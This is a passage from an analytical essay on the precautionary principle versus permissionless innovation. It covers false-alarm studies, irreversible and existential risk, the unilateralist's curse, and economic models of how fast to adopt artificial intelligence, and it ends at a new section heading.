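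In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second collection in 2013, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from four books, one of which was by Wildavsky. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist.

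Only four of the 88 cases passed as genuine false alarms: a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a long reluctance to allow food irradiation, an unneeded increase in maize planting to offset a crop disease, and the American swine flu campaign of 1976. They classified 28 of the others as real risks and 32 as still unsettled. In 11 cases regulators had never acted, in seven the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and six were trade-offs between risks.

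In the last of these cases, central foresight failed even though officials had good reasons to fear an epidemic. A new flu virus infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, killing one, and it resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everybody. One member of the official advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the committee never properly discussed this. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. There was no epidemic. By mid-December the government had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among the 40 million vaccinated people than among the unvaccinated, and officials stopped the campaign.

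Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007) had already criticised an earlier version of their study in *Regulatory False Positives*. He argued that its criteria could label a risk "real" without evidence of harm, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true value, or a statistical association as a proven cause. Some entries support his criticism, such as monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the study lists as a real risk but the FDA classes as generally safe.

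The standard of proof also favours precaution. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which requires strong evidence before calling a substance probably harmless, had found only one that qualified. Under such a standard, most false alarms will never leave the unsettled group. If all 32 unsettled cases were false alarms, the total would be 36 out of 88 cases.

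More importantly, the 88 cases are those that critics of regulation chose to complain about, so neither four in 88 nor 36 in 88 is the rate at which precaution goes wrong. The study is a fair test of the critics' examples, many of which fail, but it provides little evidence about the thousands of precautions that critics did not cite. It also cannot support its claim that false alarms are rarer than missed dangers, because it did not count missed dangers in the same way.

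Hansen and Tickner also suggest that needless rules may do only brief damage because people notice them quickly. That was true of swine flu. But American saccharin packets carried the warning until 2000, 23 years after Congress required it, and by their own account the FDA approved no new uses of food irradiation for about two decades.

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample, 31 public alarms from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected in the 1970s. Mazur checked them a generation later and, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 proved valid and 13 did not. Alarms that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government officials or campaigners, while the amount of press coverage made no difference. Mazur counted alarms whether or not a regulator acted, so the 13 are not all cases of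 needless regulation. Even so, his result suggests that the figure of four in 88 is low.

### What selected cases leave out

Warnings seem nearly always right to someone who studies only disasters. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are correct, and governments ignore them all. Readers of a book about those 50 might conclude that governments should always act on warnings, but that would have meant 950 needless rules.

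Heeding every warning might still have been worthwhile. If 50 of 1,000 warnings are real, each real danger costs £1 billion and each rule costs £20 million, then ignoring every warning costs £50 billion and heeding them all costs £20 billion, provided the rules work. If each rule costs £60 million, heeding them all costs £60 billion, which is worse than ignoring them. The share of false alarms therefore can't show which policy is better unless the costs are also known, and the cost of a needless rule is the hardest figure to find.

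The European Environment Agency's first collection is also biased towards dangers that someone foresaw. Its *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked each author to identify the first credible scientific warning and then say what the authorities did about it. The editors concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information, and the agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats the remark. This is a serious objection to the knowledge problem in cases like leaded petrol, but a collection built around early warnings has little room for dangers that nobody saw coming, so it will make knowledge look plentiful.

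Innovations that never happened are even harder to study, because nobody can interview the patients a missing drug would have cured. Peltzman had to infer the number of missing drugs from an equation. Comparing countries is more reliable where their rules differ, because a drug on sale in London but unavailable in New York leaves a record. Neither method can detect a drug that companies everywhere gave up on because they couldn't sell it in the largest market.

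### Speed, traceability and who is harmed

The cases are too few and too carefully chosen to show whether centralised or decentralised correction is faster on average. Much of the difference in how long correction took seems to come from how fast the harm appeared, whether people could trace it to its cause, and who bore it.

| Harm | How fast it appeared | Tracing it to its cause | Who bore it | How long correction took |
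|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that don't work | Weeks or months | Doctors could often tell | Patients | Market share fell about 13 per cent a year |
| Swine flu vaccine | Weeks | Clear from comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people | People who had the vaccine | Under three months |
| Thalidomide | Months | Clear once someone asked the mothers, because the injury was so rare | Users' children | Four years |
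| Leaded petrol | Years | Too faint to see in any one person | People near traffic, especially children | 50 years to the first national limits in the United States |
| CFCs | Decades | Impossible without atmospheric chemistry | Everyone | 57 years to a treaty, 13 of them after the warning |

A government agency made the fastest correction in the table when it pooled reports and corrected its own mistake. Doctors acting separately dealt with thalidomide much more quickly than anyone dealt with lead. So both centralised and decentralised systems can learn when harm is quick and easy to trace. With lead and CFCs, users' experience was almost useless, the warnings came from scientists, and only governments could make everybody stop. On this evidence, the Comparison premise is plausible for some harms at the top of the table and false for those at the bottom.

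Harm that appears later can take longer to trace to its cause, even when it affects the same kind of victim. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. Like thalidomide, DES injured their children, and the injury, a rare vaginal cancer, was just as striking. But the cancer appeared when the daughters were in their teens or twenties, and doctors did not connect it to DES until 1971.

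The three features apply equally to regulators' mistakes. The Asilomar rules hampered researchers, who noticed the effect at once, knew what was causing it, and got the rules relaxed within a few years. Software companies were in much the same position with the export controls. A patient who dies because a company dropped a drug ten years earlier will never know that the drug was possible, so nobody complains on her behalf. A regulator who waits for complaints will overlook her, just as the sellers of leaded petrol overlooked the child beside the road.

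## When an error cannot be undone

Lead and CFCs did great damage, but people were still there to find the cause and stop using them. The Recovery premise assumes that this will remain true. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that the assumption is false for one class of danger.

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An endurable risk may cause enormous destruction, but its victims can recover or cope. A terminal risk kills them or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both terminal and global, so it would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom thinks trial and error cannot work against such risks, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee each danger and pay to prevent it before it ever happened.

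The scale of a harm matters because somebody has to be left to learn from it. When a badly tested drug kills a patient, doctors can still warn other patients. If a harm that severe reached everyone, nobody would be left to use the lesson. Harm can also be irreversible without being unrecoverable. Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Australians never got rid of the rabbits, but they could apply the lesson to the next animal somebody wanted to import.

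### Five hundred trials

Suppose each trial of some technology carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of unrecoverable harm, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 trials ends in disaster is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^500 ≈ 39 per cent.

The same formula gives a manufacturer's chance of seeing a rare injury during testing. When people can recover from the injury, a high chance is useful, because the danger will probably be discovered while there is time to deal with it. When they can't, this is the chance of ruin, and the extra trials that help with discovery also make ruin more likely. To keep the total risk of 500 trials below 1 per cent, each trial would have to carry a risk of less than about 1 in 50,000.

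A clean record is less reassuring than people might expect. If the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000 per trial, there is a 61 per cent chance of getting through 500 trials without one. Statisticians would normally want about 3,000 clean trials before concluding that the risk was below 1 in 1,000. But if the risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one disaster in those trials would be 95 per cent.

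The total risk depends heavily on whether the trials are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the technology itself has a fatal flaw, which would appear the first time anyone used it. Then the first trial carries all the risk, and the other 499 add none. In this respect, 500 different designs are more dangerous than 500 copies of one design, because each design could have its own flaw.

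### When any one of five can act

Many separate trials usually require many people who can each start one. Suppose five laboratories have discovered how to make a dangerous virus, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory considers the question in good faith but has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, and the others can't undo the publication by staying silent.

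Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several people each estimate the value of an initiative and go ahead if their estimate is above zero. Their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person acting alone wrongly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, but at least one of five does so 58 per cent of the time. Nobody in the model is selfish, and people underestimate the value as often as they overestimate it. But the most optimistic person decides for everybody, and in a larger group that person's estimate is usually further from the truth.

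The result is an argument against letting each laboratory decide alone, but not against using the judgements of all five. If the laboratories voted and published only if at least three were in favour, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 41 per cent to less than 1 per cent, provided their errors were independent. A single laboratory choosing for all of them would be wrong 10 per cent of the time. A defender of dispersed knowledge can welcome the vote because it uses what all five know. But it takes away each laboratory's freedom to act on its own judgement, which decentralised experimentation requires.

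Bostrom and colleagues want people in this position to become less willing to act alone. They could discuss the matter first, or each could require a higher estimate before acting. In one of the paper's examples, two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds 1. A blog post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, criticises people for discussing the curse as if it affected everyone regardless of how they reason. The criticism is fair, but the remedy usually requires each person to have some idea how many others could act, and a scientist who has made a secret discovery may not know who else has made it.

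The problem also works in reverse. If a useful vaccine needs the approval of five agencies, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Opponents of regulation could fairly say that many approval systems suffer from this version of the curse. Still, an agency can reconsider a refusal the next year, whereas nobody can withdraw the recipe for a virus once it has been published.

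*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another blog post, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. This objection is strong for ordinary innovations but weaker for unrecoverable harm, because a mistake that ended history would not appear in the record.

### What it is worth to wait

Economists have worked out the value of keeping a decision open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how valuable it will be if left alone.

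A government could flood a valley to make a reservoir. Compared with leaving the valley alone, flooding it would gain £1 million over the next ten years. In the following ten years it would gain £4 million if the valley contains nothing special, or lose £4 million if it contains, say, a plant that yields an important medicine. The two cases are equally likely, and botanists will know in ten years which is true. For simplicity, money in the second decade counts as much as money in the first.

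Flooding the valley now is worth £1 million on average, because the possible gain and loss in the second decade cancel out. Never flooding it is worth nothing, so a government with only these two choices would build. But the government can also wait for the botanists and flood the valley only if it contains nothing special. This is worth half of £4 million, or £2 million. Waiting is the best choice even for a government with no special dislike of risk, although it means giving up a certain £1 million. The £2 million is the option value of leaving the valley alone for now.

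If the government can drain the reservoir and restore the valley at no cost, it should build at once instead of waiting, and drain the reservoir if the botanists find the plant, which is worth £3 million. Building now is also best if nobody can learn anything about the valley without flooding it, because waiting would then be worth nothing. So the case for waiting depends both on the flooding being hard to undo and on being able to learn about the valley without flooding it.

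### A model that favours going slowly

Two economic models of artificial intelligence reach opposite conclusions largely because they assume different things about how people learn of the technology's harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. After a disaster, only some sectors can switch back. The damage is proportional to the new technology's capability, so it grows over time.

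Acemoglu and Lensman ask when a planner who cared about everyone would let each sector switch. In the case they work through numerically, this should happen once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

N and O are what the sector would produce with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the extra output from switching today. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. In it, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that is stuck with the new technology. Such a sector loses what the old technology would have produced from then on, and suffers damage D times as large as what the new one produces. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate g converts a growing yearly amount into a single sum today.

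While no disaster happens, μ falls according to Bayes' rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance that a new technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. In their model, the planner should let the least dangerous sectors adopt it first, and the others as confidence grows.

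They assume that output grows by 2 per cent a year with the old technology, that the discount rate is 4 per cent, that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and that half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it. If output grows by 2.6 per cent a year with the new technology, every sector should have switched after about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the full switch should take almost 60 years. The condition above implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but it should then spread more slowly.

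Faster growth can be a reason to delay a technology for longer, because a faster-growing technology would do more damage in a disaster. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses a small part of them, while a disaster could spoil all the rest. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

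Private firms switch too early in this model if they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI could harm democracy, for example, while earning money for a social media company. A regulator could correct this with a different tax for each sector, but would need to know a great deal about the damage in each. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler rule also improves on leaving firms alone. The regulator keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and lets the others adopt it freely. The regulator still needs to know which sectors are most dangerous, but doesn't have to predict what will go wrong in them.

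### A model that favours going faster

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption. In his model, people discover harm mainly by using the technology. Full use brings a benefit b in each of two periods, but if the technology is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The technology is harmful with probability μ. If society adopts it to an extent x, between 0 and 1, in the first period, a harmful technology reveals itself with probability x. Full use therefore always reveals a harmful technology, half use reveals it half the time, and people learn nothing if they don't use it.

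If society can abandon the technology after the first period, the average value of full adoption is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is the value today of one unit of benefit in the second period. The first two terms are the benefit and expected damage of the first period. The last is the benefit of carrying on if the technology proves safe. Society should adopt if the total is positive, which means if

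μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

(Gans's manuscript of January 2024 has a minus sign in the denominator, but this doesn't follow from his formula for the value.) If b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9, the limit is about 39 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without learning. So a planner who sees a 35 per cent chance of harm should still adopt the technology everywhere. The first period will lose money on average, but the chance to learn and stop is worth more than the expected loss.

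Gans also considers the case where society can't abandon what it has adopted. The benefit of learning then has to be set against the danger of being stuck. If some adoption is worthwhile, the best amount in the first period is

x = ½ + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)),

or full adoption if the formula gives more than 1. He compares these results with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers discover harm with a fixed probability however many people use the technology. The table applies his model to the same values of b, d and δ, and assumes that the laboratory detects a harmful technology half the time.

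| Chance of harm | Learning by use, can be undone | Learning by use, cannot be undone | Lab learning, can be undone | Lab learning, cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
| 20% | Adopt fully | Adopt 69% | Adopt fully | Wait |
| 27% | Adopt fully | Adopt 45% | Wait | Wait |
| 35% | Adopt fully | Do not adopt | Wait | Wait |
| 45% | Do not adopt | Do not adopt | Do not adopt | Do not adopt |

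At a 45 per cent chance of harm, waiting for laboratory results is pointless, because a clean result would lower the chance only to 29 per cent, still above the 25 per cent limit. At 20 per cent, a society that can't undo its choice should adopt most of the technology now if it can learn only by use, but none of it yet if it can learn from laboratory tests. At 27 per cent, learning by use justifies fairly wide adoption, even though the technology looks like a bad bet and adoption can't be undone. Gans accepts that irreversibility calls for caution but shows that it doesn't always justify delay.

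### Where news of the danger comes from

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people become more confident in a technology just because time passes without a disaster. In the slower of the two examples, society learns for about 18 years before any sector uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption about learning as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also grant that early adoption may help people learn, and suggest that later work could study experiments in a few sectors.

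Their assumption is reasonable for dangers that can be found by calculation, as chemists found the danger of CFCs. With thalidomide, for example, it was true for the United States but false for the world as a whole.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves much the same in the laboratory as outside it, as with medicines or building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Generative AI in schools, for example, might make assessment harder and discourage pupils at first, but later give them new ways to learn. A short trial could find the early harms and miss the later benefits. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of his work, he also considers misinformation and the replacement of workers hard to assess without real-world use.

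These are serious harms, but people can live through them and respond. Neither model really deals with unrecoverable harm. Gans limits the damage to a fixed amount per period, and Acemoglu and Lensman assume the economy continues after the disaster. If d in Gans's model were 1,000 times b, being able to learn and stop would raise the highest acceptable chance of harm only from 0.1 to 0.19 per cent. His argument for adopting faster in order to learn therefore does little to justify taking a substantial risk of catastrophe.

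### The risks of holding back

The 1-in-1,000 figure is made up, and there is no record of past extinctions to calculate a better one from. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, asks how researchers can avoid building their own assumptions into their estimates and stop others from using the fear of catastrophe to justify dangerous actions. If the true risk is one in a million, 500 trials carry a total risk of only 0.05 per cent. But someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that the 1-in-1,000 figure is right, and otherwise no danger, should still put the total at about 4 per cent. Doubting an estimate is a reason to reduce it, perhaps by a lot, but few people would accept even a 4 per cent chance of extinction for an ordinary product.

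The history of nuclear weapons shows how well experts can estimate such a risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. As Bostrom remarks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), it was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere. A central authority decided to go ahead with both tests, so the case doesn't favour leaving such risks to central experts. But private firms would also have needed to calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite, and trial and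 error could not have replaced that calculation.

Delay may be dangerous too. Bostrom imagines that the bomb's designers had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten years to rule it out. They would have wanted to wait, but would also have feared that Germany might build a bomb first. Suppose a technology would protect people from a catastrophe that has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening each year. Waiting ten years to remove a 1 per cent risk from the technology would then expose them to a risk of about 2 per cent from that catastrophe.

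This argument is valid, but the danger of waiting is also an estimate and may be wrong. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first told nobody. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off the British project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom proposes slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first if possible. That avoids the choice between stopping everything and stopping nothing, but somebody still has to judge which technologies are dangerous and which are protective.

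A central authority's mistakes affect everyone it governs, which is a good reason to let different places make their own rules about local harms, as Clark suggested. That reason is weaker for harms that spread to everyone wherever they start, because one laboratory's mistake then affects as many people as a government's. But governments can also make mistakes that cannot be undone. Bostrom thinks a complete and permanent halt to new technology would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of what it might have achieved.

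Perhaps the best answer to Bostrom is to keep the trials small. If flooding a tenth of the valley would tell the government as much as the botanists could, the trial would be worth £1.9 million on average, almost as much as waiting for them and nearly twice as much as flooding everything. Gans favours this approach in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, where he accepts that the consequences of AI may be hard to reverse and recommends small experiments instead of a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose something similar in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator either allows immediate release or requires a limited trial, after which it decides whether to release or withdraw the system. They prefer this to a tax because developers differ in how risky they think their systems are, and a regulator can't observe these beliefs.

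A small trial may not reveal the danger. In Gans's model, using a harmful technology in a twentieth of the economy reveals the harm only 5 per cent of the time. Some harms also spread beyond the trial. Austin released only two dozen rabbits, and their descendants spread across much of Australia. Trials of things that can spread or copy themselves therefore need containment that works the first time, as well as small numbers.

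### If anyone could destroy a city

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* presents a harder case for decentralised experimentation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology.

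To show what a black ball might be like, he imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. Luckily, a bomb requires several kilograms of uranium or plutonium that is very difficult to produce. In his imagined case, anyone could make one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

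Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. Even if he had said nothing, others would have found it. And even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 such people.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at policing their citizens and cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

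In this story the Discovery premise holds, since many independent physicists would quickly find the danger, but the Recovery premise fails. After the first explosion everyone would understand what had gone wrong, but they could do little to prevent more, because glass, metal and batteries would be everywhere. A policy of letting people try things and dealing with the harm afterwards would be hopeless.

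But central foresight does no better. A committee set up in 1933 to approve research in physics would surely have consulted Rutherford, who would have told it that there was nothing to worry about. Bostrom considers what it would take to catch anybody who began to prepare an attack, a solution that doesn't require knowing in advance which invention will be the black ball. He describes a world in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and computers monitor the feeds for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if this cost about $140 a year for each person, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. In some cases governments would need such a system running before anyone made the invention.

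He acknowledges that such policing might have very serious disadvantages but says almost nothing about them, because he wants to examine only what follows from the hypothesis. Those disadvantages matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to act on the hypothesis. A government that could watch everyone all the time could also prevent anyone from removing it, and a permanent tyranny could fit his 2002 definition of an existential catastrophe. The Recovery premise is therefore a reason against building this system as well as against allowing every experiment.

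The surveillance also wouldn't help with every black ball. It could stop a lone bomber, but not a government with strong reasons to strike another first, and it wouldn't prevent an accident with a technology that everyone, including the authorities, believed to be safe.

Bostrom suggests that the balls may have different textures, which give inventors some clue to their colour before they draw them. A cheaper way to enrich uranium would clearly make nuclear bombs easier to build, so people could discourage research on it without predicting who would use it or when. For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of DNA synthesis machines being sold to anyone who wants one. Thousands of laboratories could still design their own experiments, but each would have to order its DNA from a supplier that could refuse.

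## From ignorance to a rule of permission

Few new products could destroy a city, and all four premises may well be true for many products. Even then, an official can't decide from the premises alone what to do about a product that nobody yet understands. The premises describe who is likely to learn what, but a rule must also assign what lawyers call the burden of proof, which determines who wins when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

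A jury that can't tell whether a defendant is guilty must acquit, because most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one, not because most defendants are innocent. Adam Thierer makes the same comparison in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), saying that innovations should generally count as innocent until proven guilty. He therefore needs to show that wrongly forbidding a technology is usually worse than wrongly allowing it. The Recovery premise, that people can correct their mistakes, helps him show this, but it leaves open how much damage the mistakes do first.

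### Thierer's default

In *Permissionless Innovation*, the revised edition of his 2014 book, Thierer (2016) argues that an invention should be permitted unless someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. He would require anyone who wants a restriction to justify it with a rigorous comparison of costs and benefits. He denies that this position is absolutist and leaves some room for government.

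One of his examples shows how asking an agency for permission can harm a company through delay, even when the agency gives the right answer. In the early 2000s a start-up called Free World Dialup let people call one another over the internet for free. On its American lawyers' advice, it asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that the rules for telephone companies didn't apply to it. The agency agreed after 18 months, which was quick by its standards. Meanwhile the foreign founders of Skype had gone ahead without asking and built a two-year lead, and Free World Dialup eventually closed. The story comes from the start-up's own former lawyer, and the firm might have failed anyway. The example also doesn't show whether requiring approval makes people safer, since nobody thought free calls were dangerous.

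Readers of the first edition kept asking Thierer when precaution does make sense, so he added a section on it. He says governments rightly restrict uranium and bazookas, and that precaution might make sense more generally when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. In the book he seems to want a harm to meet all these tests, but in the 2022 essay he joins them with "or". If a harm must meet every test, a 1 per cent chance of killing millions of people doesn't qualify, because it isn't highly probable, whereas if one test is enough, any tangible harm qualifies, however minor.

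The test of immediacy seems backwards. Users never discovered what lead and CFCs were doing, largely because the damage was slow, so delay should count in favour of precaution. Thierer presumably wants to exclude vague forecasts about the distant future, which are often wrong, but his test of probability already excludes them.

For most problems he prefers education, social pressure and safer design. If those fail, he would turn to remedies after the event, such as lawsuits for injury or breach of contract, and Federal Trade Commission action against unfair or deceptive business practices. He also wants every new rule about technology to lapse after 18 months to two years unless legislators renew it, which would apply trial and error to the rules as well.

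### Two kinds of precaution

Thierer's description of the precautionary principle as a demand that inventors prove their inventions harmless fits only some versions of it. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) distinguishes a weak form, which he thinks no reasonable person could reject, from a strong one.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak form of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 had gone further, stating that if the possible harms of activities "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". In 1998, environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, issued a statement that called for precautions against any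 threat to health or the environment and put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to go ahead with an activity.

| Rule | While the evidence is unclear | Who has to prove something |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution (Rio, 1992) | Governments may act against serious or irreversible threats | Neither side |
| Strong precaution (Wingspread, 1998) | The activity stops or faces controls | Whoever wants to go ahead |
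| Permissionless innovation | The activity goes ahead | Whoever wants to restrict it |

Thierer's default has more in common with the weak form than his contrast suggests. Under both, governments may act early against grave and irreversible harm and should consider the cost. They differ mainly in how much evidence a government needs before acting.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks too. His examples include the good medicines that long testing keeps from patients and the coal that people burn when a government bans nuclear power. A rule against taking any risk therefore forbids both an activity and a ban on it.

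Sunstein's best example is arsenic in drinking water. The American limit was 50 parts per billion, and officials proposed to cut it to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. On the worst assumptions, the old limit might have killed over 100 people a year, but the new one might have saved as few as six. The spending could also have killed people by making them poorer. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, so $200 million might have caused anywhere from 4 to 29 deaths. A regulator guarding against every worst case would therefore have had to tighten the limit because of the arsenic and leave it alone because of the cost. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that expensive tap water would drive people to private wells, which contained more arsenic. Sunstein doesn't vouch for any of the figures on spending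 and death, but he argues that they are plausible enough to trigger the strong precautionary principle.

He thinks the principle seems to offer clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. In October 2002, when a sniper was shooting people around Washington, some residents drove further to avoid danger and very likely put themselves at greater risk on the road.

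Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that officials neglect slow and distant dangers, and that a rule favouring caution corrects for this. Sunstein accepts that it sometimes does. But officials may be just as neglectful of the people who would lose from a ban. The main beneficiaries of genetically modified crops, for example, might be poor people who could buy cheaper and healthier food.

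Opponents of regulation like to quote Sunstein, and Thierer does so several times. But if every option carries risks, as Sunstein objects, then so does allowing a technology. His objection supports weighing the risks on each side, and is no more an argument for permitting technologies by default than for prohibiting them.

### Ignorance on both sides

The argument from knowledge has the same difficulty. If nobody can foresee what a new material will do, nobody can foresee that its harms will be mild, so ignorance alone does not show that people should be free to sell it. Thierer complains that regulators act on hypothetical worst cases and warns that, as a result, "best-case scenarios will never come about", but the best cases are hypothetical too.

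His demand for a comparison of costs and benefits makes this worse. If people know very little about a technology, nobody can produce a convincing comparison, so the technology goes ahead whether or not it is dangerous. Sunstein makes the same complaint about the strong precautionary principle, which requires innovators to give a proof of safety that they can't give. In both cases, the side that has to prove its case loses, however dangerous or safe the technology is.

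Thierer could answer that most innovations have turned out well. In the 2022 essay he quotes Daniel Castro and another policy analyst, Michael McLaughlin, who say that the great majority of innovations are beneficial and pose little risk. This is reasonable to believe, and it is a pattern prediction of the kind Hayek allowed. But anyone who makes this reply gives up the argument from ignorance, because they are claiming to know something about technologies that don't exist yet. And even if most innovations are beneficial, the harm from the rest may outweigh the gains. If 99 new products each bring a gain of £10 million and the hundredth does £1 billion of damage, the hundred together leave people £10 million worse off.

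### What permission teaches

The strongest reply to the symmetry objection is the idea behind Gans's model, that allowing a product produces information about it and banning it doesn't. If a harmful product is allowed, somebody may notice the harm, but a mistaken ban may last for ever. People who know equally little about a product can therefore agree that it is better to risk wrongly allowing it, because they can discover that mistake.

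Suppose a product has an even chance of being harmful. If it is harmless, it brings a gain of £10 million a year for ten years. If it is harmful, it causes a net loss of £15 million a year until somebody finds out and sales stop. On today's evidence the product loses £2.5 million a year on average, which makes it a bad bet. But if one year of use reveals the harm, allowing it is worth £42.5 million on average (half of £100 million minus half of £15 million), compared with zero for a ban.

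The result depends on how soon the harm is discovered. If that takes the full ten years, allowing the product loses £25 million on average. The break-even point is a little under seven years. Permission is therefore better than a ban for a harm like thalidomide's, which doctors traced in four years, but not for one like leaded petrol's. The reply also fails where people can't recover from the harm, where nobody collects the reports, or where so many people depend on the product that they keep using it anyway.

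The reply has another weakness, which defenders of permission rarely discuss. Few approval systems simply ban things. The American drug law of 1962 made companies test whether their drugs worked, usually by comparing patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't. Ordinary prescribing gives no such comparison, so a doctor whose patient recovers can't tell whether the drug helped. This is probably one reason doctors were so slow to give up the useless drugs that Peltzman studied. A duty to test can therefore produce more information than permission does. The reply is good against a flat ban, or against an agency that keeps an applicant waiting for 18 months while nobody runs any tests, but it is much weaker against an approval system that depends on good tests.

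Technology Liberation Front adds that advance rules miss unexpected harms. That is a reason to keep monitoring a product after approving it, but not to skip the tests for expected harms.

### How lawsuits inform firms

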